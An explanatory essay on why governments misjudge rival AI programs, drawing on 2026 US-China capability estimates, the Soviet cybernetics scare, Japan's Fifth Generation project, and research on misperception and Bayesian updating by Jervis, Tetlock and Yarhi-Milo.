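# Why States Misjudge Rival AI Programs: Cognitive and Organizational Causes

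## What counts as misjudging a rival's AI program?

Governments try to judge how strong their rivals are and what they intend, including in artificial intelligence. An American official deciding whether a company may sell advanced chips to China needs some view of China's AI program, meaning the companies, state agencies, machines and people that build the technology and put it to use. A Chinese official deciding how fast to replace those chips needs a view of the American program. These views can be wrong even when nobody is lying. A misperception is a belief about a rival's abilities, aims or likely actions that departs from the facts or from what the evidence supports. Governments record some of their beliefs in intelligence estimates, which are formal judgments of what a foreign actor has, wants or will do, usually with a stated level of confidence.

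Arguments about foreign AI rely on a few technical terms. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans as the standard. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, requires a system that can follow broad instructions and design its own methods for new problems, and adds that people tend to stop calling a task "AI" once computers can do it. The definition used affects any estimate of a rival's AI program. Rendall and colleagues report that many experts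 now expect AGI within a decade, while a few think it has already arrived.

In late 2026 the United States has far more compute than China and the strongest models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked one of these, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, first. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have trailed by seven months on average since 2023.

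### Ability, pace, aims and consequences

An assessor can be wrong about what a foreign program can do now, how fast it is advancing, what its leaders want from it, and how its success would affect the balance of power. The same assessor may get one of these right and another badly wrong.

States can misjudge even a rival's present ability, which looks like the easiest of the four to judge. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in which it beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within a week of the release, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published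 results on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 tasks, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

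Both reports can be accurate. A state would misjudge the program if it took one skill for the whole program, or one month's ranking for a settled position. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one company's index in July but ninth by September, because American companies had released newer models.

Judgments about a rival's pace are forecasts. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank, predicted that China would "likely" match American models that year. In June 2026, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's best model by the end of the year (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). Such forecasts depend on why the rival has been improving. American federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies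 of training their models on the output of American ones. Analysts told Osmonbekov (2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*) that Chinese laboratories have also become more efficient. Chinese models should keep trailing the models they copy if copying explains most of their progress, but they could draw level if efficiency explains most of it.

Aims are harder still to judge, because they are held by a few people who may disagree or change their minds. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote in its Annual Threat Assessment that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030." The assessment often uses words such as "probably" and "almost certainly," but not in this sentence. The unqualified wording has some basis, because in 2017 Beijing published a plan with 2030 as its target year. But leading in AI could mean spreading it through factories and hospitals,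 selling it abroad, or building AGI before anyone else. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing toward AGI or beyond, because it does not talk or behave that way in public and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A reader who takes "global AI leader" to mean "first to AGI" has added a belief that the intelligence agencies did not state.

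Analysts also disagree about what success would bring. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. That proposal makes most sense if the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Some writers think it would, but others cited by Rendall and colleagues expect countermeasures to blunt the advantage or spies to make it short-lived. RAND's commentary argued that equally capable models might not bring equal power, because the United States would still own many more chips and could use its models more.

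Outsiders can test a model, at least once its makers release it, and they can check a forecast by waiting. Historians may learn what Chinese leaders wanted in 2026 if the archives open. Nobody can yet observe how AGI affects the balance of power. Claims that are harder to check deserve less confidence, but official and public statements often sound equally sure about all four kinds.

### Who does the judging

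Intelligence agencies produce the formal estimates, most of which are secret. The American agencies also publish an unclassified assessment each year, and the AI section of the 2026 edition is about a page long. Testing bodies such as CAISI are newer. President Trump's AI Action Plan requires CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, the adoption of foreign AI systems, and the state of international competition. Legislators commission reports, hold hearings and approve funding, usually with fewer technical staff of their own than an agency has.

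AI companies also judge their rivals. They probably understand the technology better than anyone else, but they have products to sell and an interest in how AI is regulated. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calls for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals," it is hard to separate his assessment from his company's commercial interest. Think tanks and research groups such as RAND and Epoch AI work from public evidence. Forecasters attach probabilities to events, but many of the best-known forecasts are about the technology and not any one country. For example, a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts produced a combined estimate of a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047.

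Chinese officials and state media also assess AI capabilities. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent. CAISI had put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Checking whether the two figures agree requires deciding how many months a percentage point represents.

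These groups repeat one another's claims. Reporters quote a benchmarking company's ranking, and a legislator may then quote the reporters, so four statements that China has caught up may all rest on one test.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles." A missile has a range, a warhead and a location, and a satellite can photograph its silo. Rendall and colleagues also call existing assessments of AI capabilities "imprecise, lacking in scientific rigour, and frequently off target." Two governments looking at the same programs may well reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and in a crisis both might believe they would win.

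Data centers are the closest thing AI has to missile silos, because outsiders can estimate how much hardware they hold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one large site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a widely used American AI chip. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, and the cooling suggests how much electricity the computers draw. Combined with what Huawei has disclosed and which chips it can get, the electricity figure suggests how many chips are inside. To add up different kinds of chip, analysts divide each one's peak speed by that of an H100, a method that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. A wrong assumption at any stage carries through to the total. Even a correct total measures only the hardware, because satellite images don't reveal whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers'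 questions, or how well the engineers use them. ChinaTalk also set out to estimate China's national total, hoping that Washington secretly kept a credible estimate but not knowing whether it did.

Foreign secrecy is not the only difficulty, because people misjudge new technologies in general, including their own. Horowitz describes a life cycle in the gap between a technology's perceived and actual effectiveness. During an early period of hype, users overestimate the technology and trust machines too much. Disappointments and accidents then lower expectations while the technology keeps improving, which produces a "trust gap" in which it works better than people think. In the American Civil War, for instance, Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature. With experience, perception comes to match reality. Horowitz calls this last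 stage calibration, using the word more loosely than forecasters, who mean the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen.

Horowitz writes about armed forces deciding whether to trust their own AI, especially near nuclear weapons, and presents the curve as a conceptual model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never follow it. Still, it seems reasonable to apply the idea to judgments of a rival. An official who overrates what AI can do for the American military will probably overrate what it can do for China's, and an official stuck in the trust gap will probably underrate both. Knowing which models China has would not correct either mistake. The idea applies less well when national pride or fear makes the two judgments differ, since an official may think their own country's AI is magical and a rival's is a clumsy imitation.

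### Wrong estimates and faulty ones

A state can misjudge a rival's AI program by believing in a threat that does not exist (a false positive) or by missing one that does (a false negative). American leaders would make the first error if they became convinced that China was running a secret crash program to build AGI when it was not, and the second if China had such a program and they dismissed the signs. Missing a real program could mean surprise and, on some views, lasting inferiority. A false alarm could lead the United States to rush and neglect safety. Rendall and colleagues add that the false alarm might become true, since China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

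An assessor with fixed evidence cannot reduce both errors at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret program, and that a certain pattern of chip purchases would appear in 80 percent of cases where there is a program and 20 percent where there is none. The pattern appears. The chance that the program exists is now

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31

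so anyone who sounds the alarm will be wrong about two times in three. Waiting for stronger evidence would cut down the false alarms, and would also let some real programs through. Which policy is better depends on how bad each mistake would be, and the evidence about chips cannot settle that.

The two labels suit yes-or-no questions. For quantities, such as a lead in months, "overestimate" and "underestimate" are more natural terms unless a decision depends on a threshold.

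A sound estimate can turn out to be wrong. Events that an analyst gives a 70 percent chance should fail to happen about three times in ten. If ten unrelated forecasts at 70 percent all came true, the analyst was probably underconfident, since well-calibrated forecasts would all come true only about 3 percent of the time. RAND called its prediction for 2025 "likely," and it failed by Epoch AI's index, which shows Chinese models no closer than four months behind since 2023. But "likely" leaves room for failure, and one miss is little evidence of poor reasoning. A careless guess can also turn out to be right.

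Forecasters can be judged fairly by outcomes only over many forecasts, and a government gets few chances to find out whether a rival built AGI in secret. A warning may also not come true because somebody heeded it and acted. For a single large judgment, a better test is whether the evidence the assessors had at the time supported the confidence they stated.

### Where the errors come from

When the evidence did not support the conclusion, the fault lies in the reasoning or in the institution around it. Psychologists and foreign policy scholars distinguish two kinds of bias. Unmotivated bias comes from ordinary shortcuts in reasoning. An analyst who remembers the headlines about Kimi K3 in July more easily than the rankings in September may think China is closer than it is, despite having nothing to gain from the belief. Motivated bias comes from wanting or needing a certain answer. When a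 strong Chinese model appears, an official who has spent years defending restrictions on chip sales, and needs them to have worked, might accept at once that its makers copied American models but demand much more proof that they found a cheaper way to train. An opponent of the restrictions may do the reverse, and the evidence is mixed enough for both to feel reasonable.

Outsiders can't easily tell motivated errors from honest ones. Motivated errors should match the interests of the people who make them, but honest beliefs often do too, because people who fear China are more likely to take jobs countering it. Threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports, can be sincere or calculated. Rendall and colleagues think some Americans who speak of an AI race "probably believe their own narratives," while others may be exaggerating on purpose.

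Both kinds of bias are cognitive causes, since they work inside a person's head. So is the habit of fitting new evidence to old beliefs, as when an analyst convinced that Chinese laboratories only imitate treats each new model as another imitation. Organizational causes lie in how an institution divides work, passes information along and rewards its staff. Suppose one office tests Chinese models and another follows Chinese politics. The testers have a score within days, while the political analysts are still unsure and ask for another month. The briefing goes out with only the score, so the minister who reads it has a firm idea of what China can do and vaguely assumes that China therefore intends to do it. This can happen even if everyone in both offices reasons well. In practice the two kinds of cause mix, and Horowitz warns that organizational routines can combine with individual biases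 in ways that are hard to predict.

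## What happened when the United States judged foreign computing programs before?

In the early 1960s some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would win the Cold War by using computers to run its whole economy. Twenty years later many Americans feared that Japan would use artificial intelligence to take over the computer industry. Neither happened. Both programs are long over, and the CIA has declassified some of its reports, so researchers can compare what Americans believed with what the programs contained.

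### The cybernetics scare

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, a field that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1948. Its main idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and corrects itself. The Soviet press attacked cybernetics as pseudo-science in Stalin's last years, but after his death Soviet scientists revived it and stretched it to cover almost anything done with a computer. According to the historian Slava Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), Soviet enthusiasts then proposed building regional computer centers, linking them in a national network and using it to plan the economy. In October 1961 the Communist Party wrote cybernetics into its new program.

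Two months before that, CIA research staff had reported that the Soviets were ready to use cybernetic control "for the shaping of society as a whole." The agency set up a special branch under analyst John J. Ford to study the subject. On 15 October 1962, Ford was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the secretary of defense when news that Soviet missiles were in Cuba interrupted the talk.

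Officials asked Ford for more as the missile crisis unfolded. On 17 October he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, writing as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. Ford warned that the communist countries had a joint program to win the East-West conflict through cybernetics and that the United States had no program. Three days later Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have "a radically new production technology," with whole groups of industries run by "self-teaching computers." If Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished." Within five days, Ford's informal talk, which the CIA had not endorsed, had led a White House aide to warn of national defeat.

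### What the CIA saw and what was there

CIA analysts, working chiefly from open Soviet literature, judged Soviet AI research about level with American research and likely to advance at least as fast (CIA, 1964). They attributed the pace to official support. They also took the unusual freedom of Soviet debates about AI as a sign of how much the regime cared about it. In June 1962, for example, about 1,000 specialists had met in Moscow and argued over whether a machine could think. The analysts said nobody could yet evaluate AI's potential, but they were more confident about hardware, predicting that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build whatever the theorists designed.

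Two years later, the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) listed six new cybernetics institutes, which roughly doubled the total, and at least four new journals. The number of computer centers that "might become nodes" in a national information network had risen from 240 to 350 in a year. According to a footnote, the extra 110 were centers "built or identified" during 1965, so part of the increase may have come from the CIA noticing centers that already existed. The total also did not show how many computers each center had or whether any of them could exchange data.

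In fact, the centers rarely had more than one machine and were not part of any network, according to Baltic Worlds. All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The CIA reported in February 1964 that architects were drawing up plans for the network's headquarters on a chosen site in Moscow. At the time, the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was responsible for designing the system, was working in a few rooms without a computer. It got its first one in 1967, a slow machine with little memory, and put it in a local high school because its own building was not ready. Its first network linked only that machine and one in Leningrad.

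Soviet politics had stalled the plan. Officials whose power depended on managing the economy by hand delayed it with reviews and reorganizations. The Ministry of Defense was building its own network, and the economists asked to share it. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for, that the economists got none, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

Gerovitch thinks the CIA's analysts mistook Soviet cyberneticians' enthusiasm for government policy. That seems right about the network, but the mistake was less foolish than it now looks, because the Party had put cybernetics into its official program, which is better evidence of policy than a scientist's speech. The 1966 report also cautioned, sensibly, that the network was at an early stage and that the main Soviet weakness was in manufacturing computers, not scientific knowledge. But its summary concluded that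 Soviet efforts had accelerated markedly, and a busy reader would probably have remembered that and the 350 centers.

Parts of the program were real. CIA's *Weekly Surveyor* (1969) described a cybernetics institute in Kiev with 2,600 employees and several computers, though it took the description from an East German newspaper. The best early attempt to separate the real parts from the rest was Kassel's *Soviet Cybernetics Research* (1971), a RAND study for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Kassel found that Soviet engineers were having some success automating individual factories, but that the plan for automated management of the whole economy was an "apparent failure," at least for the time being.

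Kassel also relied on open Soviet publications, but he checked them against one another. The Moscow institute's plan had six parts in 1964, five in 1966 and three in a 1968 book. The director said that in its first year the institute had saved the country about half a billion rubles by planning freight shipments. Kassel doubted that anyone could have designed such a system, installed it and collected the savings so quickly. He also looked at 42 papers by the director, of which 16 dealt with automation or cybernetics in the national economy and the rest with the economics of the chemical industry. Kassel had several more years of evidence, but a skeptical reader could have questioned the freight claim when it was made in 1964.

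### Wiesner's panel

In November 1962, after the missile crisis had eased, Schlesinger took the matter to President Kennedy, who asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare the American and Soviet efforts. Wiesner had run the electrical engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and regarded Wiener as a mentor. He recruited computer scientists, mathematicians, a psychologist, a physiologist and two economists, and the panel met several times in 1963.

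One of the economists was Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize. Arrow thought that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the combined efforts of American corporations to run themselves by mathematical methods. He said the Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data but nobody had worked out how to use it. Baltic Worlds presents this as part of the panel's work, but its notes date Arrow's letter, now among Schlesinger's papers, to 1 November 1962, almost four weeks before Kennedy dictated his memorandum. Arrow had therefore written his rebuttal within two weeks of Schlesinger's warning, but the alarm still reached the President.

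Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who took part in the panel's work, later recalled that the CIA had sent Kennedy a thick report on a Soviet plot to conquer the world with cybernetics. The panel called it "a fairy story." Simon joked that the panel had been too honest, since confirming the threat could have won American AI research "all the funding it could possibly use" for years. The panel's judgment deserves some extra trust because it went against its members' interest in funding. Still, Simon was writing in 1991, after the outcome was known. Wiesner was not neutral either. He thought the idea of a "cybernetics gap" was "ridiculous in the extreme," and by February 1963 he was already writing of a Soviet "cybernetics binge."

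From 1963 ARPA lavishly funded American AI research at MIT and elsewhere. Gerovitch does not show that the scare caused this, and ARPA's computing chief had his own interests in the subject. Other people gained more directly from the scare. George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré, sent Wiesner a manuscript predicting that a "computer gap" would soon replace the missile gap, the mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead in long-range missiles. Wiesner thought little of the idea but sponsored Paloczi-Horvath's research and helped to get the book published. Soviet cyberneticians also stood to gain, since they made many of the claims that frightened Washington while asking their own government for money and machines.

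The panel's verdict did not settle the matter inside the government. Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended the study, but the CIA kept issuing reports. It sent its February 1964 report to about a hundred people across the Pentagon, the State Department, NASA and other agencies. In November Ford gave his warning in public, and an Air Force commander concluded that Moscow might one day impose a computerized system of control on the United States. Wiesner traveled to the Soviet Union that year to look for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

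### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan announced its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project at an international conference in Tokyo in 1981 and ran it from 1982 to 1992. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which many foreigners credited with Japan's postwar growth, sponsored it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut*, the original aim was a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. It was to have 1,000 processors working in parallel, dividing a problem among them instead of taking its steps one at a time. Programmers would use logic programming, in which they write facts and rules and the computer works out what follows.

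Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, did more than any other American to raise the alarm. He had pioneered expert systems, programs that imitate the judgment of a specialist such as a doctor or a chemist. American AI was short of money because ARPA had cut its support in the 1970s, when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how Japanese planners consulted Feigenbaum and invited him to speak at the Tokyo conference, where he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense, warning of the threat from Japan.

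In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that knowledge was becoming more important to national wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, they reasoned, so it had no choice but to dominate the computer industry and build a "knowledge industry." They concluded that Japan's project must be a bid to become the world's leading industrial power. If it succeeded, they wrote, the United States would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society." They called on the United States to respond with a large national project.

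This argument moves from what Japan needed to what it was trying to do, and then to what it would probably achieve, and each step needs its own evidence. American companies had underrated Japanese industry before, so Japan's success with cars and consumer electronics lent some support to the last step, but building a better car from known engineering is a different task from making a computer reason.

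Some AI researchers pointed this out at the time. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, worked on giving computers common sense, which was also among the project's goals. When he visited the Japanese institute, he asked who was working on common-sense reasoning and learned that nobody was. The institute then had about 40 engineers, all under 35, on three-year loans from Japanese computer companies. McCarthy expected the parallel machines to work because building them was ordinary engineering, but he thought the grander goals required scientific discoveries, which nobody can schedule. He agreed with Feigenbaum that expert systems would become more important, but he wanted the United States to fund researchers' own proposals and feared that a single national plan would back the wrong ideas.

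Joseph Weizenbaum, another AI researcher, noticed that the predictions were old. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and had predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Simon was thus much more skeptical of Soviet computers than of his own.

The critics did not stop the spending. Thirteen American corporations formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year program worth about $1 billion. Britain funded the Alvey program at $500 million, and the European Community funded ESPRIT, its information technology program, at $1.5 billion over five years. By Garvey's figures, the three government programs came to about $3 billion, six times the $500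 million he gives for the Japanese project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that Japan ended up spending less, 54.15 billion yen or about $417 million, and that the project involved around 100 young engineers.

The book's effect on this spending is hard to determine. Feigenbaum later said it had "a huge influence" on Strategic Computing by winning over congressional staff. He was in a position to know, but he also had reason to remember his own book as important. Fear of Japanese industry was already widespread and Cold War tension was rising again, which may also have encouraged the spending.

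The Japanese showed their machine in the United States in 1989, seven years into the project. It was about the size of two refrigerators and did not talk. It had 16 processors, and its makers said they had left a 64-processor version in Japan because it was too heavy to bring. The editor of a trade newsletter pointed out that 64 processors was a long way from 1,000. The makers acknowledged that they had not made the AI advances they originally expected. The managing director told the Los Angeles Times that parallel processing was now the main goal and that progress there was satisfactory. American computer scientists who saw the demonstration were impressed, and one said that the Japanese had pioneered some aspects of the technology.

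### Did Americans misread the project's aims?

Garvey argues that the foreign alarm was wrong about Japan's purpose as well as its prospects. The project concentrated on basic research and had no plans for commercial products. In a later article, Garvey calls it open, international, meant for the public good, and the first large national AI program free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. There is good evidence that it was open. The American who hosted the 1989 demonstration said that the Japanese were "completely open to us" and published all their results in research journals.

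However, a country can run an open project and still want to win. The sponsor was a ministry of trade and industry, and the engineers came from computer companies and would go back to them. In *The Next Generation Computer*, Donahue describes the project as a decade-long effort to overtake the American computer industry. Both accounts could be true, since a government can fund public research in the hope that its own companies will benefit most. Garvey's evidence gives strong reason to doubt that there was a plan for world domination, but little reason to doubt ordinary commercial ambition.

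The forecast that the project would succeed was wrong, and the error had less to do with Japan than with the technology. Expert systems disappointed their buyers in the United States too, and the American boom was over by the end of the 1980s. Feigenbaum knew the Japanese project better than almost any other American, but he seems to have overrated it partly because he overrated his own kind of AI, as Horowitz's account of hype would suggest. McCarthy saw many of the same facts about Japan and was less worried because he expected slower progress from everybody.

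Self-interest may also have played a part. Garvey presents the alarm as a deliberate plan to revive funding after promises had stopped working, and AI researchers in several countries did get money from it. Feigenbaum may still have believed what he wrote, having spent his career on expert systems.

No panel like Wiesner's corrected the mistake, and the machine's limits became obvious only after governments had committed the money. Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s, and Americans worried less about Japan. Many American experts called the Fifth Generation a failure and said they had never believed in the threat. Few judged the Western programs by the same standard. A participant at a Strategic Computing conference considered that program already a success because, he said, "We've got the money."

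### How far the two cases generalize

Both episodes are well known because the alarms were false. Anyone who picks cases this way will find overestimates, however often American analysts were right or underestimated foreign programs. Fewer historians also study accurate estimates. To learn which error is more common, a researcher would have to list American estimates of foreign programs without regard to how they turned out, and then score them all.

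States also underestimate rival programs, and American officials would have been better served by more alarm about the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA named mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet test, but the test took place in August 1949.

China's AI program has also produced more than the two earlier programs did. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) treats the Fifth Generation as a precedent for the rivalry between the United States and China and draws policy lessons from it. But in his 2018 essay, Garvey allowed that the Chinese threat, unlike the Japanese one, might have some substance, and events since then have supported him. China's best models are already public and only months behind the best American ones, whereas the Soviet network never grew beyond two computers and Japan never built a machine that could hold a conversation.

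## Why can the same evidence about a rival's AI support opposite conclusions?

Feigenbaum and McCarthy disagreed about Japan's Fifth Generation project largely because each fitted the evidence to what he already believed about AI. Psychologists call this tendency cognitive consistency. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how it affects foreign policy in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) and expanded the argument in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

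### How beliefs absorb evidence

People tend to perceive what they expect. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman tested how quickly people recognized playing cards, some of which were the wrong color, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognize the odd cards and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. After correctly identifying one odd card, they spotted others much faster. A government may likewise fail for a while to recognize an unfamiliar kind of foreign program, even when it can see the evidence.

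Beliefs have more influence when people hold them confidently and when the evidence is ambiguous. Evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous. Jervis compares the problem to looking at a ball with one eye closed. A golf ball close up and a basketball farther away can cast the same image on the retina, so without other clues the viewer can't tell which it is.

He also thinks officials and scholars more often hold on to a view too long than drop it too soon. One reason is that evidence arrives a little at a time. Someone who believes the American lead in AI is safe can discount each new Chinese model because, say, it is weak on one test or a few months late. The same models might change that person's mind if they all appeared in one week.

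Jervis doubts that wishful thinking explains as many of these errors as people suppose. Writing during the Vietnam War, he noted that the United States would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but it took ambiguous evidence to mean the opposite because that was what it expected. An American official who dreads a Chinese lead in AI may likewise see signs of one everywhere because the official expects it.

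### Why some of this is rational

In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, which he thought unreasonable. He crossed out one of his two observations, put a question mark beside the other, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis does not think this was foolish. Most odd readings are mistakes, and an astronomer who treated every one as a discovery would get nowhere. He also doesn't think Winston Churchill was more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain. Churchill was right about Hitler, but he fitted each Nazi action to his own theory much as Chamberlain did.

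Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much influence an earlier belief should have. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose two analysts are judging whether China has a secret crash program to build AGI. The believer puts the chance at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, and the skeptic puts it at 20 percent, or 1 to 4. Then several leading Chinese researchers stop publishing, and the analysts agree that this is twice as likely if the program exists as it is if it doesn't.

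Believer: 4/1 × 2 = 8/1, or 89 percent

Skeptic: 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, or 33 percent

The skeptic and the believer have both reasoned correctly and moved in the same direction, but they still disagree about whether the program probably exists. A minister who heard only their conclusions might think one of them had ignored the news. The skeptic would need four pieces of evidence this strong to reach 80 percent, where the believer began, and by then the believer would be at 98 percent. The four pieces would also have to be independent, not repetitions of one test result.

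The analysts could also disagree about what the silence means. The believer might think silence is three times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't, because the state would pull its best people out of public work. The skeptic might think it is only half as likely, because a government with something to hide would tell its scientists to keep publishing, and might find companies guarding commercial secrets a better explanation.

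Believer: 4/1 × 3 = 12/1, or 92 percent

Skeptic: 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 11 percent

When the same news drives people who disagree further apart, psychologists call it belief polarization, and they have often treated it as a sign of irrationality. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that people who reason soundly can also polarize, depending on how they think the evidence and the possible explanations are connected. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) had already questioned whether people resist unwelcome evidence as much as classic studies suggested.

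Henderson and Gebharter point out in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that trust in the source also matters. Suppose an informant reports that the program exists. The believer thinks the informant knows the truth half the time and otherwise guesses at random, so the report is three times as likely if the program is real (75 percent) as if it is not (25 percent). The skeptic thinks the informant always guesses, so the report is not evidence either way. The believer's confidence that the program exists rises to 92 percent, while the skeptic's stays at 20. For the skeptic's confidence to drop to 11 percent, he would have to think the informant is wrong two times in three, perhaps because somebody is feeding the informant false stories.

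Under Bayes' rule, it is still a mistake to count a belief twice. The believer can reasonably suspect that an unmarked building in a satellite photograph belongs to the program. But if such buildings are equally common in countries with and without secret programs, the photograph is no evidence that the program exists, and the estimate should stay at 80 percent. An analyst who raises it has used the belief to interpret the photograph and then used the photograph to support the belief. Jervis warns officials that many events give their views less independent support than they think.

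### How experts explain away a failed forecast

In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999, reprinted 2002), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recorded how specialists who had made conditional forecasts about real events reacted to the results. Those who had been wrong defended their theories by saying that the conditions they had set were never met, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it would still happen later.

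Any of these defenses can be true. Someone who predicted that China would match American models in 2025 could fairly say in 2026 that the gap had been small and the forecast was early. But experts use such arguments selectively, since those whose forecasts succeed seldom volunteer that they were almost wrong. Tetlock found that experts tended to be overconfident and to keep beliefs after forecasts based on them had failed, especially if they liked simple explanations and wanted questions settled.

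Tetlock later measured this in a project that ran for almost 20 years, which Collins summarizes in his notes, *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who draw on many ideas "foxes". When events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59 percent of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. If the skeptic in the example above should have moved from 20 to 33 percent, a typical fox would have reached about 28 percent and a typical hedgehog less than 23, and both would have felt that they had taken the news into account.

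### Leaders and intelligence agencies watch different things

People in the same government often look at different evidence about a rival. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study which signs of hostile intent the Carter and Reagan administrations used to judge the Soviet Union, and which ones Britain used to judge Nazi Germany. Leaders relied on vivid information, especially their impressions from personal meetings, and on their own theories about which actions reveal a rival's aims. Intelligence agencies relied mainly on the rival's military strength, which they had the most practice in measuring.

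President Carter's advisers disagreed about what Soviet actions meant. When Moscow backed Ethiopia against Somalia in 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought the move was part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was taking an opportunity. Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and then said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. His reaction was partly personal, because he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and thought they had reached an understanding. Vance considered the invasion an aberration with mainly defensive motives.

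None of the three cited the Soviet military buildup to explain his view of Soviet aims. Formal intelligence estimates from the same years relied on it heavily, and agencies that rated Soviet forces as stronger also expected Moscow to behave more aggressively.

Something similar happened under Reagan, who came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over four summit meetings. Gorbachev also made real concessions, including signing a treaty on intermediate-range missiles largely on American terms and withdrawing from Afghanistan. But Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense until late 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither meant the Soviet Union had given up its "long-term aggressive designs." Yarhi-Milo argues that simple Bayesian accounts cannot explain such cases, because contrary evidence should at least have lowered Weinberger's confidence. That is probably right, although someone who thought an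 aggressive Soviet leader would have made the same concessions to gain time could have ignored them without being inconsistent.

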